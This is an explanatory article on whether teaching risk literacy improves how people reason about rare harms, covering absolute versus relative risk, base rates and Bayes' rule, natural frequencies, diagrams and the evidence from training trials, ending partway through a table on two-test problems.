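# Does teaching risk literacy improve how people reason about rare harms?

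## What risk literacy is and how its improvement is measured

Risk literacy is the ability to interpret information about risk accurately and use it in judgments and decisions. Most of that information is numerical, such as the chance that a medicine causes a blood clot or the share of positive test results that are false alarms. Since the 1990s, psychologists, doctors and mathematics teachers have run trials of courses meant to improve risk literacy. Some of these courses take less than ten minutes.

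Perrin, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Numerate people are less likely to be biased by regular science reporting*, define risk literacy as the ability to evaluate and understand risk. Aven (2023), in *Risk literacy*, adds the purpose of supporting appropriate decisions. This addition matters for judging a course, because someone who understands a leaflet but then chooses as if they had never read it has shown only comprehension.

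Numeracy is the ability to understand and work with numbers, including proportions and probabilities. Risk literacy depends heavily on it, but a person can be good with percentages and still misunderstand a danger. Perrin and colleagues gave 200 students four news reports of studies that had found two things occurring together, such as long hours of television and dementia, and asked how far each report showed that one caused the other. Students with better scores on a scientific reasoning test were less prone to the mistake of inferring causation (a correlation of −0.28, where 0 means no relation and −1 a perfect inverse one). Numeracy scores had almost no direct relation to this mistake (−0.08).

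### Absolute and relative risk

Absolute risk is the chance of a harm, such as 3 in 1,000. Relative risk compares two chances, as in "50% higher". A relative figure alone doesn't show how likely the harm is, and readers' guesses can be badly wrong when the harm is rare. In 1995, British news media and letters to doctors warned that a newer type of contraceptive pill raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. Many women stopped taking the pill, and many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The review *Words or numbers?* gives the absolute increase as 0.014%. That is a rise from about 14 women in 100,000 to about 28.

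The same gap appears when a measure lowers a risk. *Chances and risks in medical risk communication* (Hoffrage and Koller, 2015) gives the example of 200 women aged 50 to 69. Over twenty years, 4 of them die of breast cancer without screening and 3 die of it with screening. Leaflets could truthfully describe this as a 25% reduction in deaths from breast cancer, a reduction of 0.5 percentage points in the risk of dying from it, or one woman benefiting for every 200 who attend screening.

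Percentages of percentages also cause confusion. A "50% increase" on a risk of 10% makes 15%, but Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks* that a reader may add 50 percentage points and get 60%. Percentage points measure the simple difference between two percentages, and researchers also use them to report gains from teaching. A class that goes from 15% correct to 56% has gained 41 points.

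Some risks are small on each occasion but add up. Cumulative risk is the chance that a harm happens at least once over many exposures or years. It equals 1 minus the chance of avoiding the harm every time.

### A positive test for a rare condition

The base rate is how common a condition or event is in a population before anyone considers evidence about a particular case. A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another is true. The order matters, since most people with measles have a rash but very few people with a rash have measles.

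Suppose a condition affects 1 person in 10,000. A test detects 99% of cases (its sensitivity) but also gives a positive result for 1% of healthy people (its false-positive rate). If someone with no symptoms tests positive, how likely are they to have the condition?

It is tempting to answer 99%. That, however, is the chance of a positive result given the condition, and the question runs the other way. Hoffrage and Koller turn such figures into counts of people in three steps, which work here on an imagined population of a million:

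1. Apply the base rate. One in 10,000 of a million is 100 people with the condition, which leaves 999,900 without it.
2. Apply the sensitivity. The test picks up 99 of the 100 and misses one.
3. Apply the false-positive rate. One per cent of 999,900 is 9,999 healthy people with a positive result.

| | Have the condition | Do not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result | 99 | 9,999 | 10,098 |
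| Negative result | 1 | 989,901 | 989,902 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

So 99 of the 10,098 people with a positive result have the condition, which is 1 in 102, or about 1%. This share is called the positive predictive value. The test is a good one, and a positive result raises this person's chance of having the condition roughly a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000. The positive predictive value is still low because healthy people outnumber those with the condition by 9,999 to 1, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms. Base-rate neglect is the mistake of judging a case by the specific evidence, here the test result, while giving too little weight to the base rate.

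The general formula is Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. Fenwick, Campitelli and Thompson (2026), in *Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*, set it out in a short form, where P(H|D) means the probability of the hypothesis H given the data D:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) ÷ P(D)

P(H) is the base rate and P(D|H) the sensitivity. Problems seldom supply P(D), the overall chance of a positive result, so the solver has to build it from the two ways a positive result can arise:

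P(D) = P(D|H) × P(H) + P(D|not H) × P(not H)

With the figures above, the numerator is 0.99 × 0.0001 = 0.000099. False positives contribute 0.01 × 0.9999 = 0.009999, so P(D) is 0.010098. Dividing the numerator by P(D) gives 0.0098, again about 1%. Multiplying each term by a million gives the counts in the table.

Those counts are natural frequencies, meaning risk information that starts from one group of people and follows it through each step. Gigerenzer (2011), in *What are natural frequencies?*, requires the number to be a joint one, such as the number of women who have breast cancer and also test positive. "20 in every 1,000 people who took the drug had diarrhoea" is a simple frequency, and it saves the reader no arithmetic. In 2011 one medical review favoured natural frequencies and a trial in another journal found against them, but Gigerenzer showed that the trial had tested only simple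 frequencies, so the two findings did not conflict. Natural frequencies save arithmetic because they already include the base rate. Sensitivities and false-positive rates leave it out, so the solver must multiply it back in.

People therefore answer better when they are given the table instead of the percentages, even without any teaching. Fenwick and colleagues cite an estimate that correct answers rise from roughly 4% to 24%. This is a format effect, whereas a training effect is a change in answers that comes from teaching and appears on problems without the helpful format.

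### Knowing a figure and reasoning with it

Doctors learn about sensitivity and false-positive rates in their training, but many cannot work out what the numbers imply. Friederichs, Birkenstein and colleagues (2020), in *Risk literacy assessment of general practitioners and medical students*, sent German general practitioners a mammography case with all the figures needed to calculate the chance of cancer after a positive result. The correct answer was 9.2%. Fewer than a quarter of the doctors came close, and 71.6% answered above 80%. Only about a tenth of the doctors approached replied, and Friederichs and colleagues suspect that those who did were more confident with numbers. If so, the profession as a whole would do worse.

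Getting the number right is only part of the skill. Binder and colleagues (2022), who design courses for medical and law students, distinguish calculation from two further abilities: judging how the answer changes when an input changes, and explaining the result to a layperson. If the condition in the example affected 1 person in 100, testing a million people would yield 9,900 true positives and 9,900 false ones, so a person who tested positive would have a 50% chance of having the condition. A student who had only memorised "a positive result means 1%" would be wrong by 49 percentage points.

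Researchers often measure general skill with probabilities using the Berlin Numeracy Test, which has four short questions. One asks how many times in 50 throws a five-sided die will show an odd number (30). Another asks how likely a poisonous mushroom is to be red, given how common red mushrooms are and how often each colour is poisonous, which has the same structure as the screening problem. Perrin and colleagues added three questions to distinguish between people across a wider range of ability. In the German study, doctors with an average of 26 years of practice scored 2.33 out of 4 and third-year medical students scored 2.34, so experience alone does not seem to build the skill. The scores are related to performance on medical problems, since doctors who solved the mammography case averaged 3.00 and the others averaged 2.11.

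The test is better suited to comparing people than to measuring the effects of teaching. It has too few questions to show much improvement in using one particular method, and people who take it twice see the same questions both times. Trials of teaching therefore usually need their own problems.

### What counts as improvement

Saying that a risk literacy course "worked" can mean several things. A trainee nurse might spend an hour learning to turn test accuracy into counts of people. The possible results range from basic to advanced, and evidence of a basic result is weak evidence of a more advanced one.

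1. **Correct answers straight after teaching.** The nurse solves screening problems that afternoon, with the method fresh in mind.
2. **Correct answers weeks later.** Retention is how much of the gain remains at a later test.
3. **New kinds of problem.** Near transfer is success on new problems of the trained structure, such as a doping test in place of a mammogram. Far transfer is success on problems of another structure, such as a risk that builds up over years, or in real situations where nobody prompts the method.
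4. **Unprompted use.** The nurse reads about a new screening test and, with no examiner in the room, asks how common the disease is.
5. **Real decisions.** The nurse, or a patient whom the nurse advises, chooses differently because of it.

Decisions are also the hardest outcome to score. Two people who understand a risk equally well may reasonably choose differently because one minds the side effects more. A trial that counts any change of choice as a success may therefore be measuring persuasion rather than risk literacy.

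### What a sound trial needs

Gigerenzer gave 160 gynaecologists a mammography problem at the start of a training session. The correct answer was about 9%, but 60% of the doctors chose 80% to 90%, and 19% chose 1%. By the end of the session, 87% could do the calculation. It is hard to know how much of this improvement came from the teaching, because Gigerenzer reports no comparison group of doctors who answered twice without the session. He also doesn't report a later test.

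People do better on a second test even when nobody has taught them anything. Suppose a hospital gives 100 staff ten risk problems, then a lecture that teaches them nothing, then ten similar problems. Their average rises from 3.0 correct answers to 4.2. Another 100 staff, who take both tests but spend the lecture hour at their normal work, also go from 3.0 to 4.2. Both groups improved only through practice, because they got used to the wording or learned from the first test which approaches didn't work.

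Researchers compare gains across tests with different scales by dividing the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is a standardised effect size, often Cohen's d. If the standard deviation in the hospital was 3 problems, the rise of 1.2 gives d = 0.4. The average second score is then higher than about two thirds of the first scores, provided the scores follow a bell curve.

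Practice gains of that size are common. Scharfen, Peters and Holling (2018), in *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests*, pooled 122 studies with 153,185 people and found that scores rose with repetition and levelled off after the third sitting. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, put the average gain at 0.37 to 0.42 when people retake an identical test and at 0.22 to 0.23 when they take an alternate version. The gain often hardly shrinks if only the surface of the questions changes, such as when the same sum is set about a new disease. These figures come from ability tests in general, not from risk problems, but they are large enough to worry about because Friederichs and colleagues planned their study around 0.40 as the smallest difference that would matter.

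An untaught control group accounts for the effect of practice, since its members practise too. Participants must be assigned to groups at random, or the keener people will sign up for the course. The trial also needs a delayed test, and test problems that are not already in the format the course taught. If the course teaches counts of people and the final test supplies such counts, a high score may be due to the format rather than the teaching.

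A German trial meets all these conditions. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2025) reports on 515 law and medical students, whom the researchers randomly assigned to one of four short computer courses or to no course. They randomised within each subject. This was wise because the medical students had much better school mathematics grades and outscored the law students throughout. Every test problem gave plain probabilities with no diagram, and an answer had to be within half a percentage point of the correct value to count as correct. The later tests included a problem from the other profession's field, such as prenatal screening for law students, which measures near transfer because the problem's structure stays the same. Payment depended on attending all three tests, and all 515 students came back about eight weeks later.

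The students began at about 15% correct. Those taught natural frequencies without a diagram had gained 41 percentage points by the end of the day. The untaught students gained about 11 points, perhaps helped by two questions that appeared in every test, so the training effect was 30 points. Eight weeks later, the taught students were 19 points above their first test and the untaught students about 10, which reduced the training effect to about 9 points. Without the untaught group for comparison, the course would have appeared about twice as effective at that stage as it was.

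## What clearer numbers achieve without any teaching

A hospital that wants patients to understand their test results could send them on a course or, much more cheaply, rewrite its leaflets. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published an experiment on how much presenting the numbers differently can improve people's reasoning without instruction.

One of their problems concerned breast screening. In the version with percentages, 1% of women have breast cancer, 80% of women with cancer test positive, and so do 9.6% of women without it. In the version with natural frequencies, 10 of every 1,000 women have cancer, 8 of those 10 test positive, and so do 95 of the 990 women without it. Participants had to work out how likely a woman who tests positive is to have cancer, which is just under 8%. On problems of this kind, they answered 16% correctly when they saw percentages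 and 46% when they saw natural frequencies.

The two versions contain the same information, but the percentages require every step of Bayes' rule. Someone working with counts only has to add 8 to 95 and answer "8 out of 103".

### How much the format helps

Dozens of experiments have repeated the comparison. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) presented early results of a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies. The full version followed in 2017. It covered 35 studies with 9,611 participants and produced the estimate of 4% correct with percentages and 24% with natural frequencies.

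That gain looks different in relative and absolute terms, just as the risk from the contraceptive pill did. Correct answers become six times as common, but 76 people in 100 still get the problem wrong.

Results vary a good deal around this average. Fenwick and colleagues put the usual range with natural frequencies at 20% to 50%, depending on the task, and report that diagrams reliably improve answers. McDowell and Jacobs found in their early analysis that the advantage of counts shrank when both versions of a problem came with a diagram, and also when both supplied only the two figures needed for the final step. A diagram therefore seems to provide some of the same help as the counts.

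Many people fail even when they only have to add two whole numbers. *Comprehension and computation in Bayesian problem solving* points out that students and even children can manage the arithmetic, but that many people don't see which numbers to use or won't make the effort. Small extra demands also make people do much worse. In four laboratory studies reported in *The effects of mental steps and compatibility on Bayesian reasoning* (Ayal and Beyth-Marom, 2014), people did better on questions about frequencies only if the solution took a single mental step and the data were also given as frequencies.

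### Why this is not education

The writer of a leaflet that uses natural frequencies does the hard part for the reader by choosing a population and applying the base rate to it. Suppose a woman reads such a leaflet and correctly concludes that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. A month later her father brings home a leaflet about another test, which gives a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. This leaflet has no counts, and nobody has taught her how to work them out.

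Experiments on format can't say whether she would cope, because they score the answer to the problem on the page and stop there.

### Two explanations for the effect

Psychologists agree that natural frequencies help but have argued for decades about why. The answer matters to anyone designing a leaflet or a course because it determines what else should work.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's explanation belongs to a school of thought called ecological rationality, which judges a way of thinking by how well it fits the surroundings in which people use it. The argument has four steps:

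1. Long before anyone invented probabilities, people learned about risks by meeting cases one at a time. A healer might remember 8 people with a certain rash who fell seriously ill and 95 with the same rash who did not.
2. Such a tally already contains the base rate, so the healer can judge the next patient correctly without considering how common the illness is.
3. The mind's procedures for judging risk developed to work on tallies like this.
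4. Percentages are the wrong input for those procedures. A pocket calculator designed for Arabic numerals fails when someone enters Roman ones, although it can multiply perfectly well.

According to Fenwick and colleagues, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby went further and proposed that people have evolved reasoning mechanisms that take in frequencies and produce frequencies.

The rival explanation is the nested sets account. It needs no special link between the mind and counting:

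1. The answer to a screening problem is a share of a group, namely the women with cancer among all the women who test positive.
2. Percentages hide this group. The 80% refers to women with cancer and the 9.6% to women without it, and neither figure refers to women who test positive.
3. People who can't see the group fall back on a quick impression, and often just repeat the sensitivity.
4. Anything that makes the groups visible prompts more careful reasoning and leaves an easy sum. Counts do this, but a good diagram should do it too.

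Ecological rationality predicts that counts have an advantage other aids can't easily match, and that nearly everyone benefits from them with little effort. The nested sets account predicts that percentages become manageable once people can see the groups, and that people who are good at deliberate reasoning gain most. Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer tested this contrast between automatic and analytical thinking in *Ecological rationality or nested sets*. They report that differences in how people process information predict who reasons well, which ecological rationality does not easily explain.

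The effect of diagrams also counts against a unique role for frequencies. So do the experiments in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, where people worked on the problems with a pack of cards they could rearrange. Their answers improved even when the problem gave probabilities rather than frequencies.

The same experiments also pose a problem for the nested-sets account, because making all the groups explicit in the pack did not fully explain the improvement. An earlier result is also hard for it to explain. In one version of a 1995 experiment, Gigerenzer and Hoffrage told people only that 10.3% of women test positive and that 0.8% have cancer and test positive. This removed the base rate and left a single division, but only 28% of answers were correct, compared with 50% for the matching version in counts. A defender of nested sets could reply that 0.8% still doesn't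 look like a part of 10.3%, but that would make the account hard to refute, since any format that works could be said afterwards to have made the groups visible.

The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Fenwick and colleagues note that both treat the nesting of one group within another as important. Both therefore favour natural frequencies over simple frequencies such as "800 of every 1,000 women with cancer test positive". Researchers have used training experiments to test the two accounts against each other.

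### Who gains least

Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave 346 college students two problems, one about a prenatal test for Down's syndrome and the other about drunk drivers and car accidents. Each student got one problem in percentages and the other in natural frequencies. The students also took an 11-question numeracy test, which Chapman and Liu used to divide them into higher and lower numeracy groups.

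| Problem | Numeracy | Correct with percentages | Correct with natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down's syndrome test | Higher | 1% | 27% |
| Down's syndrome test | Lower | 0% | 7% |
| Car accidents | Higher | 7% | 31% |
| Car accidents | Lower | 1% | 10% |

Counts added about 25 percentage points for the more numerate students and 7 to 9 points for the less numerate. Chapman and Liu took the prenatal problem from an earlier experiment by Bramwell, West and Salmon, who gave it to obstetricians, midwives, pregnant women and the women's companions. In that experiment counts helped only the obstetricians. The pregnant women and their companions, for whom hospitals write leaflets, did equally badly with both formats.

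The wrong answers give some idea of how people go wrong. In the prenatal problem, 90 affected babies and 99 unaffected ones test positive, so the correct answer is 90 out of 189. Some students wrote 90 out of 10,000. They had found the right babies but compared them with every baby in the problem instead of with those who had tested positive. Chapman and Liu suggest that less numerate people may not firmly grasp what a conditional probability is, or may be unable to tell which numbers belong in the calculation.

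They also see a problem for evolutionary explanations, since evolution shapes a whole species and not just its more numerate members. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a person could inherit a feel for tallies and still struggle with a written problem with six numbers.

Simpler formats sometimes help less numerate people more. Chapman and Liu describe an experiment by Ellen Peters and colleagues in which people compared hospitals by their staffing. The less numerate chose better when shown nurses per 100 patients rather than patients per nurse, while the format made little difference to the more numerate. Understanding the figure was enough to choose well in that task, but screening problems also require a calculation, which less numerate readers get stuck on. A leaflet for the public should therefore give the calculated result, that 8 of the 103 women who test positive have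 cancer.

### Turning counts back into percentages

Some people who are given numbers in a helpful format convert them into a less helpful one. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* describes an experiment with 180 students at the University of Regensburg in Germany, most of whom were training to teach mathematics. Each student solved one problem with percentages and one with natural frequencies, and wrote down all the calculations. 49% of the students converted the natural frequencies into probabilities before calculating, while only 18% converted the percentages into natural frequencies.

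| Format of the problem | Format used in the calculation | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | Natural frequencies | 61% |
| Percentages | Natural frequencies | 53% |
| Percentages | Probabilities | 13% |
| Natural frequencies | Probabilities | 9% |

How the students used the numbers mattered far more than their format. The researchers attribute converting the counts to a mental set, the habit of applying a familiar method even when an easier one is available. They also suspect that students don't see counts as quite proper mathematics.

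These students chose their own method, so the better ones might have preferred counts. But those training for the most academic type of German school, who got 50% of their answers right against 21% for the rest, were no more likely to calculate with counts. The wording of the question may have encouraged conversions, though, because it asked for a "proportion", whereas most experiments ask for so many people "out of" so many.

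The experiment also hints that a helpful format teaches little. The researchers varied the order of the problems, so about half of the students worked on a problem in counts before they saw the percentages. Even if every student who converted the percentages to counts was in that half, nearly two thirds of that group did not use the method they had just seen.

### Two tests in a row

Doctors often follow a positive result with a second test. The first test's positive predictive value then becomes the base rate for the second, and the original counts no longer give the answer.

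*Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* (Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese, 2025) compared natural frequencies with odds and likelihood ratios in this situation. The 167 medical students and 162 psychology students each worked with both formats, in random order. Odds compare the people who have a condition with those who don't, so if 10 people in 1,000 have a virus, the odds are 10 to 990. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate. Schulz and colleagues reused the figures from the mammography problem for an unnamed virus, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 8.

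Each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by the likelihood ratio. One positive test turns odds of 10 to 990 into 80 to 990, and a second turns them into 640 to 990. With natural frequencies, the first step is easy, because 8 infected and 95 uninfected people test positive. For the second step, the student has to work out that 80% of the 8 and 9.6% of the 95 will test positive again, which leaves about 6 infected people among 15. Both methods give a roughly 40% chance of infection.

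When the problem involved a single test, 36.2% of the students answered correctly with natural frequencies and 21.6% with odds. When it involved two tests, 4.9% answered correctly with natural frequencies and 10.6% with odds. Of the 119 students who had solved the single-test problem with natural frequencies, only 12 went on to solve the two-test problem. The most common mistake on the two-test problem was to repeat the answer for one test.

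Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015) reported that natural frequencies help in complex tasks as well as simple ones. Schulz and colleagues explain the difference by noting that previous experiments with two tests supplied counts for both, so participants only had to pick out the right ones. Counts can therefore still help with a second test if someone else has already worked them out. The same limitation applies when a patient's own risk differs from the average in the leaflet, because the counts have to be recalculated from the new base rate.

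This evidence is too weak to justify switching every textbook to odds. Nearly nine in ten students got the double-test problem wrong even with odds, and students found this format harder to understand. Schulz and colleagues also accepted answers given as odds, so students didn't have to take the last step of converting them to probabilities. The calculation assumes that the two tests make their errors independently, which real tests on the same person often don't.

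### A news story about mushrooms

Absolute and relative risks ought to be an easier case. If a journalist states the absolute risks, the reader has nothing left to calculate.

In March 2019, Farmer and colleagues worked with BBC News to publish two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in memory and thinking. One version gave absolute risks: about 9 in 100 people who ate more than two portions of mushrooms a week had the condition, compared with 19 in 100 of those who ate fewer than one. The other said only that eating more than two portions lowered the chances by 50%. A link at the end led to a survey, and 1,093 readers gave usable answers. They were assigned at random either to repeat the figures they had read or to work out the risk in the other format.

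The main comparison is between 313 readers who saw the absolute risks and tried to recall them, and 189 who saw only the 50% figure and tried to estimate the absolute risks.

| | Recalled after the absolute version | Estimated after the relative version |
|---|---|---|
| Median error, higher risk (19 in 100) | 0 points | 11 points |
| Median error, lower risk (9 in 100) | 0 points | 6 points |
| Average error, higher risk | 5.6 points | 16.1 points |
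| Average error, lower risk | 3.5 points | 9.4 points |

Of the people who read the relative version, 97% gave wrong estimates. Their median estimates, 17 and 9 in 100, were still surprisingly close because guesses that were too high cancelled out guesses that were too low.

The comparison is lopsided because the readers who did well were remembering the right figures from a few minutes earlier, while those who did badly had never seen them and had to guess. The experiment shows that people can't reliably work out a number that a journalist has left out. That is a good reason to print the number, but it isn't evidence that absolute risks improve anyone's reasoning.

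The randomisation was also incomplete. The absolute version was the default on the BBC website, and only readers with suitable browser settings could receive the relative one, so 647 people in the analysis had read the absolute version and 446 the relative one. People with different browser settings may differ in other ways. This could hardly explain an 11-point gap, but it makes the exact figures less reliable. The readers had also volunteered for the survey, and four fifths of them had a university degree.

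For editors, the most useful result may be that readers found the version with absolute risks as interesting as the one with relative risks and, overall, as easy to understand. Readers of the relative version rated it harder to understand if they had first tried to estimate the absolute risks, apparently because only then did they notice that information was missing.

Neither risk in the story was rare. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the group's guesses would be as good for a disease with a base rate of 1 in 10,000. Very small chances also raise their own presentation problems.

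### How the choice of statistic shifts decisions

A change of format can alter what people choose as well as what they understand. Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues (2009), in *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction*, asked 2,978 internet users to imagine that they had high cholesterol and that a doctor had offered them statins, pills that lower it, to be taken daily at $50 a month. Their ten-year risk of coronary heart disease was 6% without statins, and the pills would reduce it by 30% in relative terms. The absolute reduction was 1.8 percentage points, from 60 people in 1,000 to 42.

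The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see the benefit in one of six forms. One was the relative reduction. The other five were absolute, and included natural frequencies and the number of people who would have to take statins for one of them to benefit. Of those who saw the relative reduction, 74% decided to take the pills, compared with between 51% and 56% in each of the five absolute groups.

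There is no single correct answer about whether to take statins, since a person who hates taking pills may sensibly refuse them. Carling and colleagues therefore first asked everyone how much they would mind heart disease, the cost and the daily pill. In all six groups, people who cared more about heart disease relative to the cost and bother were more likely to choose statins. But seeing the relative figure raised the share choosing statins by about 20 percentage points, both among people who cared a lot and among those who cared less. The pills and their benefits were identical, so many of these decisions must have depended on which statistic people saw.

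The way a risk reduction is presented can also influence doctors. Farmer and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of doctors agreed that a new drug was effective when they read about a relative reduction in deaths, compared with 68% when they read about the same reduction in absolute terms.

In the statin trial, natural frequencies led to much the same choices as the other absolute figures, although more people said they understood natural frequencies well (86%, against 73% to 78% in the other groups). The 20-point difference may not carry over to real patients, because the participants were unusually well educated, most had little personal experience of heart disease or high cholesterol, and none had to pay for the pills or take them.

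## Teaching people to use a base rate

Courses in base rates teach people to work out the chance that someone who tests positive has the condition, a figure that a good leaflet would give them. Suppose a woman's father brings home a leaflet that gives only the test's sensitivity, 90%, and its false-positive rate, 5%. On a course, she would first learn that she also needs the base rate, which is the proportion of men like her father who have the condition. Suppose it is 2%, and her father has tested positive.

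### The frequency method and the rule method

Most courses teach one of two ways to combine the three figures. The frequency method turns them into counts of imaginary people:

1. Choose a population. A thousand men will do. A hundred would be too few, because 2 of them would have the disease and 1.8 would have it and test positive.
2. Split the population by the base rate. 20 men have the disease and 980 don't.
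3. Split each part by the test result. Of the 20 men with the disease, 18 test positive and 2 test negative. Of the 980 without it, 49 test positive and 931 test negative.
4. Add up the positives. 18 and 49 make 67.
5. Divide. 18 of the 67 men who test positive have the disease, or about 27%.

By the same counts, 931 of the 933 men who test negative don't have the disease, so a negative result is right 99.8% of the time.

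The rule method puts the probabilities straight into Bayes' rule:

(0.90 × 0.02) ÷ (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 0.018 ÷ 0.067 = 0.27

The frequency method saves no arithmetic when a problem is stated in percentages. It takes six operations here, counting the subtraction that gives 980, while the rule takes five. The saving described earlier applies only when readers are given the counts. The method's advantage for learners is that they have no formula to remember and every intermediate result is a group of people. Someone who misplaces a decimal point when using the rule and gets 0.49 instead of 0.049 may not notice. The same mistake with counts gives 490 false alarms among 980 healthy men, which is plainly half of them rather than 5%.

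### Four diagrams

Courses usually teach the frequency method with a diagram. The most common is the frequency tree, which has the 1,000 men at the top, branches to 20 and 980 below, and the four groups of 18, 2, 49 and 931 at the bottom. Its weakness is that it doesn't show the total of 67, so the learner has to know to add the 18 and the 49, which are on different branches.

A double tree fills this gap by continuing downwards. It recombines the four groups by test result, into 67 positives and 933 negatives, and then joins these at the bottom into the original 1,000. The answer is then one number in the diagram divided by another.

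A unit square shows the groups as areas. On a square with sides of 100 millimetres, a vertical line cuts off a strip 2 millimetres wide for the men with the disease. Shading 90% of the strip's height gives 180 square millimetres of true positives, and shading 5% of the height of the rest gives 490 square millimetres of false positives. The chance that a man who tests positive has the disease is the true-positive area divided by the total shaded area, or 180 out of 670. The square shows why a small error rate matters so much in a large group. However, the strip for a condition that affects 1 person in 10,000 would be too thin to draw.

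Proportional bars use length in place of area. One bar stands for the men with the disease and another for those without it, and their lengths match the base rate. If the two bars together measure a metre, they are 2 and 98 centimetres long. The learner marks off the part of each bar that tests positive, 1.8 and 4.9 centimetres. Comparing these lengths gives the odds that a man who tests positive has the disease, 18 to 49, without a formula.

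Diagrams help even people who have had no lessons. Fenwick and colleagues cite estimates that adding a diagram raises correct answers from 4% to 26% when the problem gives percentages, and from 24% to 47% when it gives natural frequencies. In another experiment they describe, advanced medical students read the answer from double trees that already contained all the numbers. They solved 73% of the problems when the trees showed probabilities and 80% when they showed counts. These results reflect how the problems were presented, but a course has to teach people to draw the diagram themselves.

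Researchers disagree about which diagram to teach. In two experiments with 148 and 143 university students, the unit square led to better answers than the tree. But in the German trial of 515 law and medical students, the double tree suited students whether they were weak or strong at maths, while the unit square favoured the stronger ones.

### What an hour of teaching achieves

In *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*, Feufel, Keller and colleagues (2023) tested a one-hour class on 577 final-year medical students in Germany. The class began with five minutes on why test results are hard to interpret and five on how to draw a frequency tree. The students then spent half an hour in groups of four, using a pocket calculator to fill in trees for real medical tests. In the last twenty minutes they presented their answers and discussed how to explain such results to patients.

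Immediately before and after the class, the students answered two questions from the Berlin Numeracy Test. The mushroom question gave percentages. In a forest, 20% of the mushrooms are red, and 20% of the red ones and 5% of the others are poisonous. How likely is a poisonous mushroom to be red? The frequency method converts these percentages to counts. Of 100 mushrooms, 20 are red, and 4 of those are poisonous. The other 80 also include 4 poisonous ones, so the answer is 4 out of 8, or 50%. The second question gave counts of men inside and outside a town's choir and asked how likely a man was to be a member.

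| Question | Correct before the class | Correct after the class |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms (percentages) | 36% | 64% |
| Choir (natural frequencies) | 68% | 89% |

On the mushroom question, 173 students switched from a wrong answer to a right one, and only 8 switched from right to wrong. Neither question was about medicine, so the students must have learned something more general than how to read a mammogram.

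It is less certain how much of the 28-point gain came from the teaching. The course was part of the students' timetable, and Feufel and colleagues acknowledge that they could not include an untaught control group. The students also answered the same two questions twice, about an hour apart. Feufel and colleagues think it implausible that seeing the questions once before could have produced such large gains. They are probably right that it couldn't explain all of the gains, but the untaught students in the trial of 515 improved by about 11 points in a day. If practice helped as much here, the teaching would account for about 17 points.

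Feufel and colleagues conclude that medical schools should teach the method and that test manuals should also print natural frequencies, because students did best with both. However, the choir question always came in counts and the mushroom question always in percentages, so the gap between 89% and 64% is partly due to the different questions. Feufel and colleagues accept that the choir question may have been slightly easier, since it had two kinds of people and the other had three colours of mushroom. The advice to do both is still reasonable, because more than a third of these future doctors could not solve a problem in percentages after the class.

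### Ten minutes and a video

Some courses are much shorter. The tutorial in Talboy and Schneider's *Improving Accuracy on Bayesian Inference Problems Using a Brief Tutorial* (2016) took less than ten minutes. It guided each learner through building a graph or a table from one example, then showed how to calculate the positive predictive value. Fenwick and colleagues report that 70% to 72% of the taught participants solved at least one problem afterwards, compared with just under 55% of the untaught ones.

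That is a gain of 15 to 17 points for very little time, and this study had a comparison group. But solving "at least one" problem is a generous standard, and all the problems used natural frequencies. The learners got better at picking the right numbers out of a helpful format, but they didn't have to convert percentages, as the woman with her father's leaflet needs to.

In *A visualization technique for Bayesian reasoning*, Jeffrey Starns and colleagues developed the proportional bars and used a video to teach people how to use them. Participants first solved problems with no help, then watched the video and solved more. Fenwick and colleagues report that the answers came much closer to the correct odds, that the benefit remained when people had no bars to look at, and that in some cases it equalled the benefit of explicit lessons in Bayes' rule. The researchers measured how far each answer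 was from the correct odds, so the improvement can't be compared with the percentages of correct answers in other trials. They also acknowledged that the bars work less well for extreme probabilities, which matter most for rare harms.

Some students in classes that used the bars could still reconstruct Bayes' rule from them. Marking off 90% of a bar 2 centimetres long is the same operation as multiplying 0.90 by 0.02. In one classroom exercise with a spatial method, 86% of students did the division correctly and 76% the multiplication, but only 69% did both. Vargas, Starns and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Visualization on Students' Understanding of Probability Concepts*, still describe good ways of teaching Bayesian reasoning in the classroom as elusive.

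### From one test to two

Real diagnoses are often more complicated than the problems in these courses. A mammogram may be unclear, or a doctor may order an ultrasound after a positive mammogram. Hoffrage, Krauss and colleagues (2015), in *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, examined whether people who learn the simple case can apply what they learned to cases like these.

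Researchers gave 78 advanced medical students in Berlin one of three randomly assigned versions of a two-page sheet on how to solve the ordinary mammography problem. The first explained how to put the percentages into Bayes' rule. The second explained how to convert the percentages into counts and draw a frequency tree. The third supplied the counts and explained only the tree. All the students then attempted one problem with unclear test results and one with two tests.

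| What the sheet taught | Format of the test problems | Correct: unclear results | Correct: two tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | Percentages | 18% | 22% |
| Converting percentages and drawing a tree | Percentages | 40% | 40% |
| Drawing a tree from counts | Natural frequencies | 73% | 81% |

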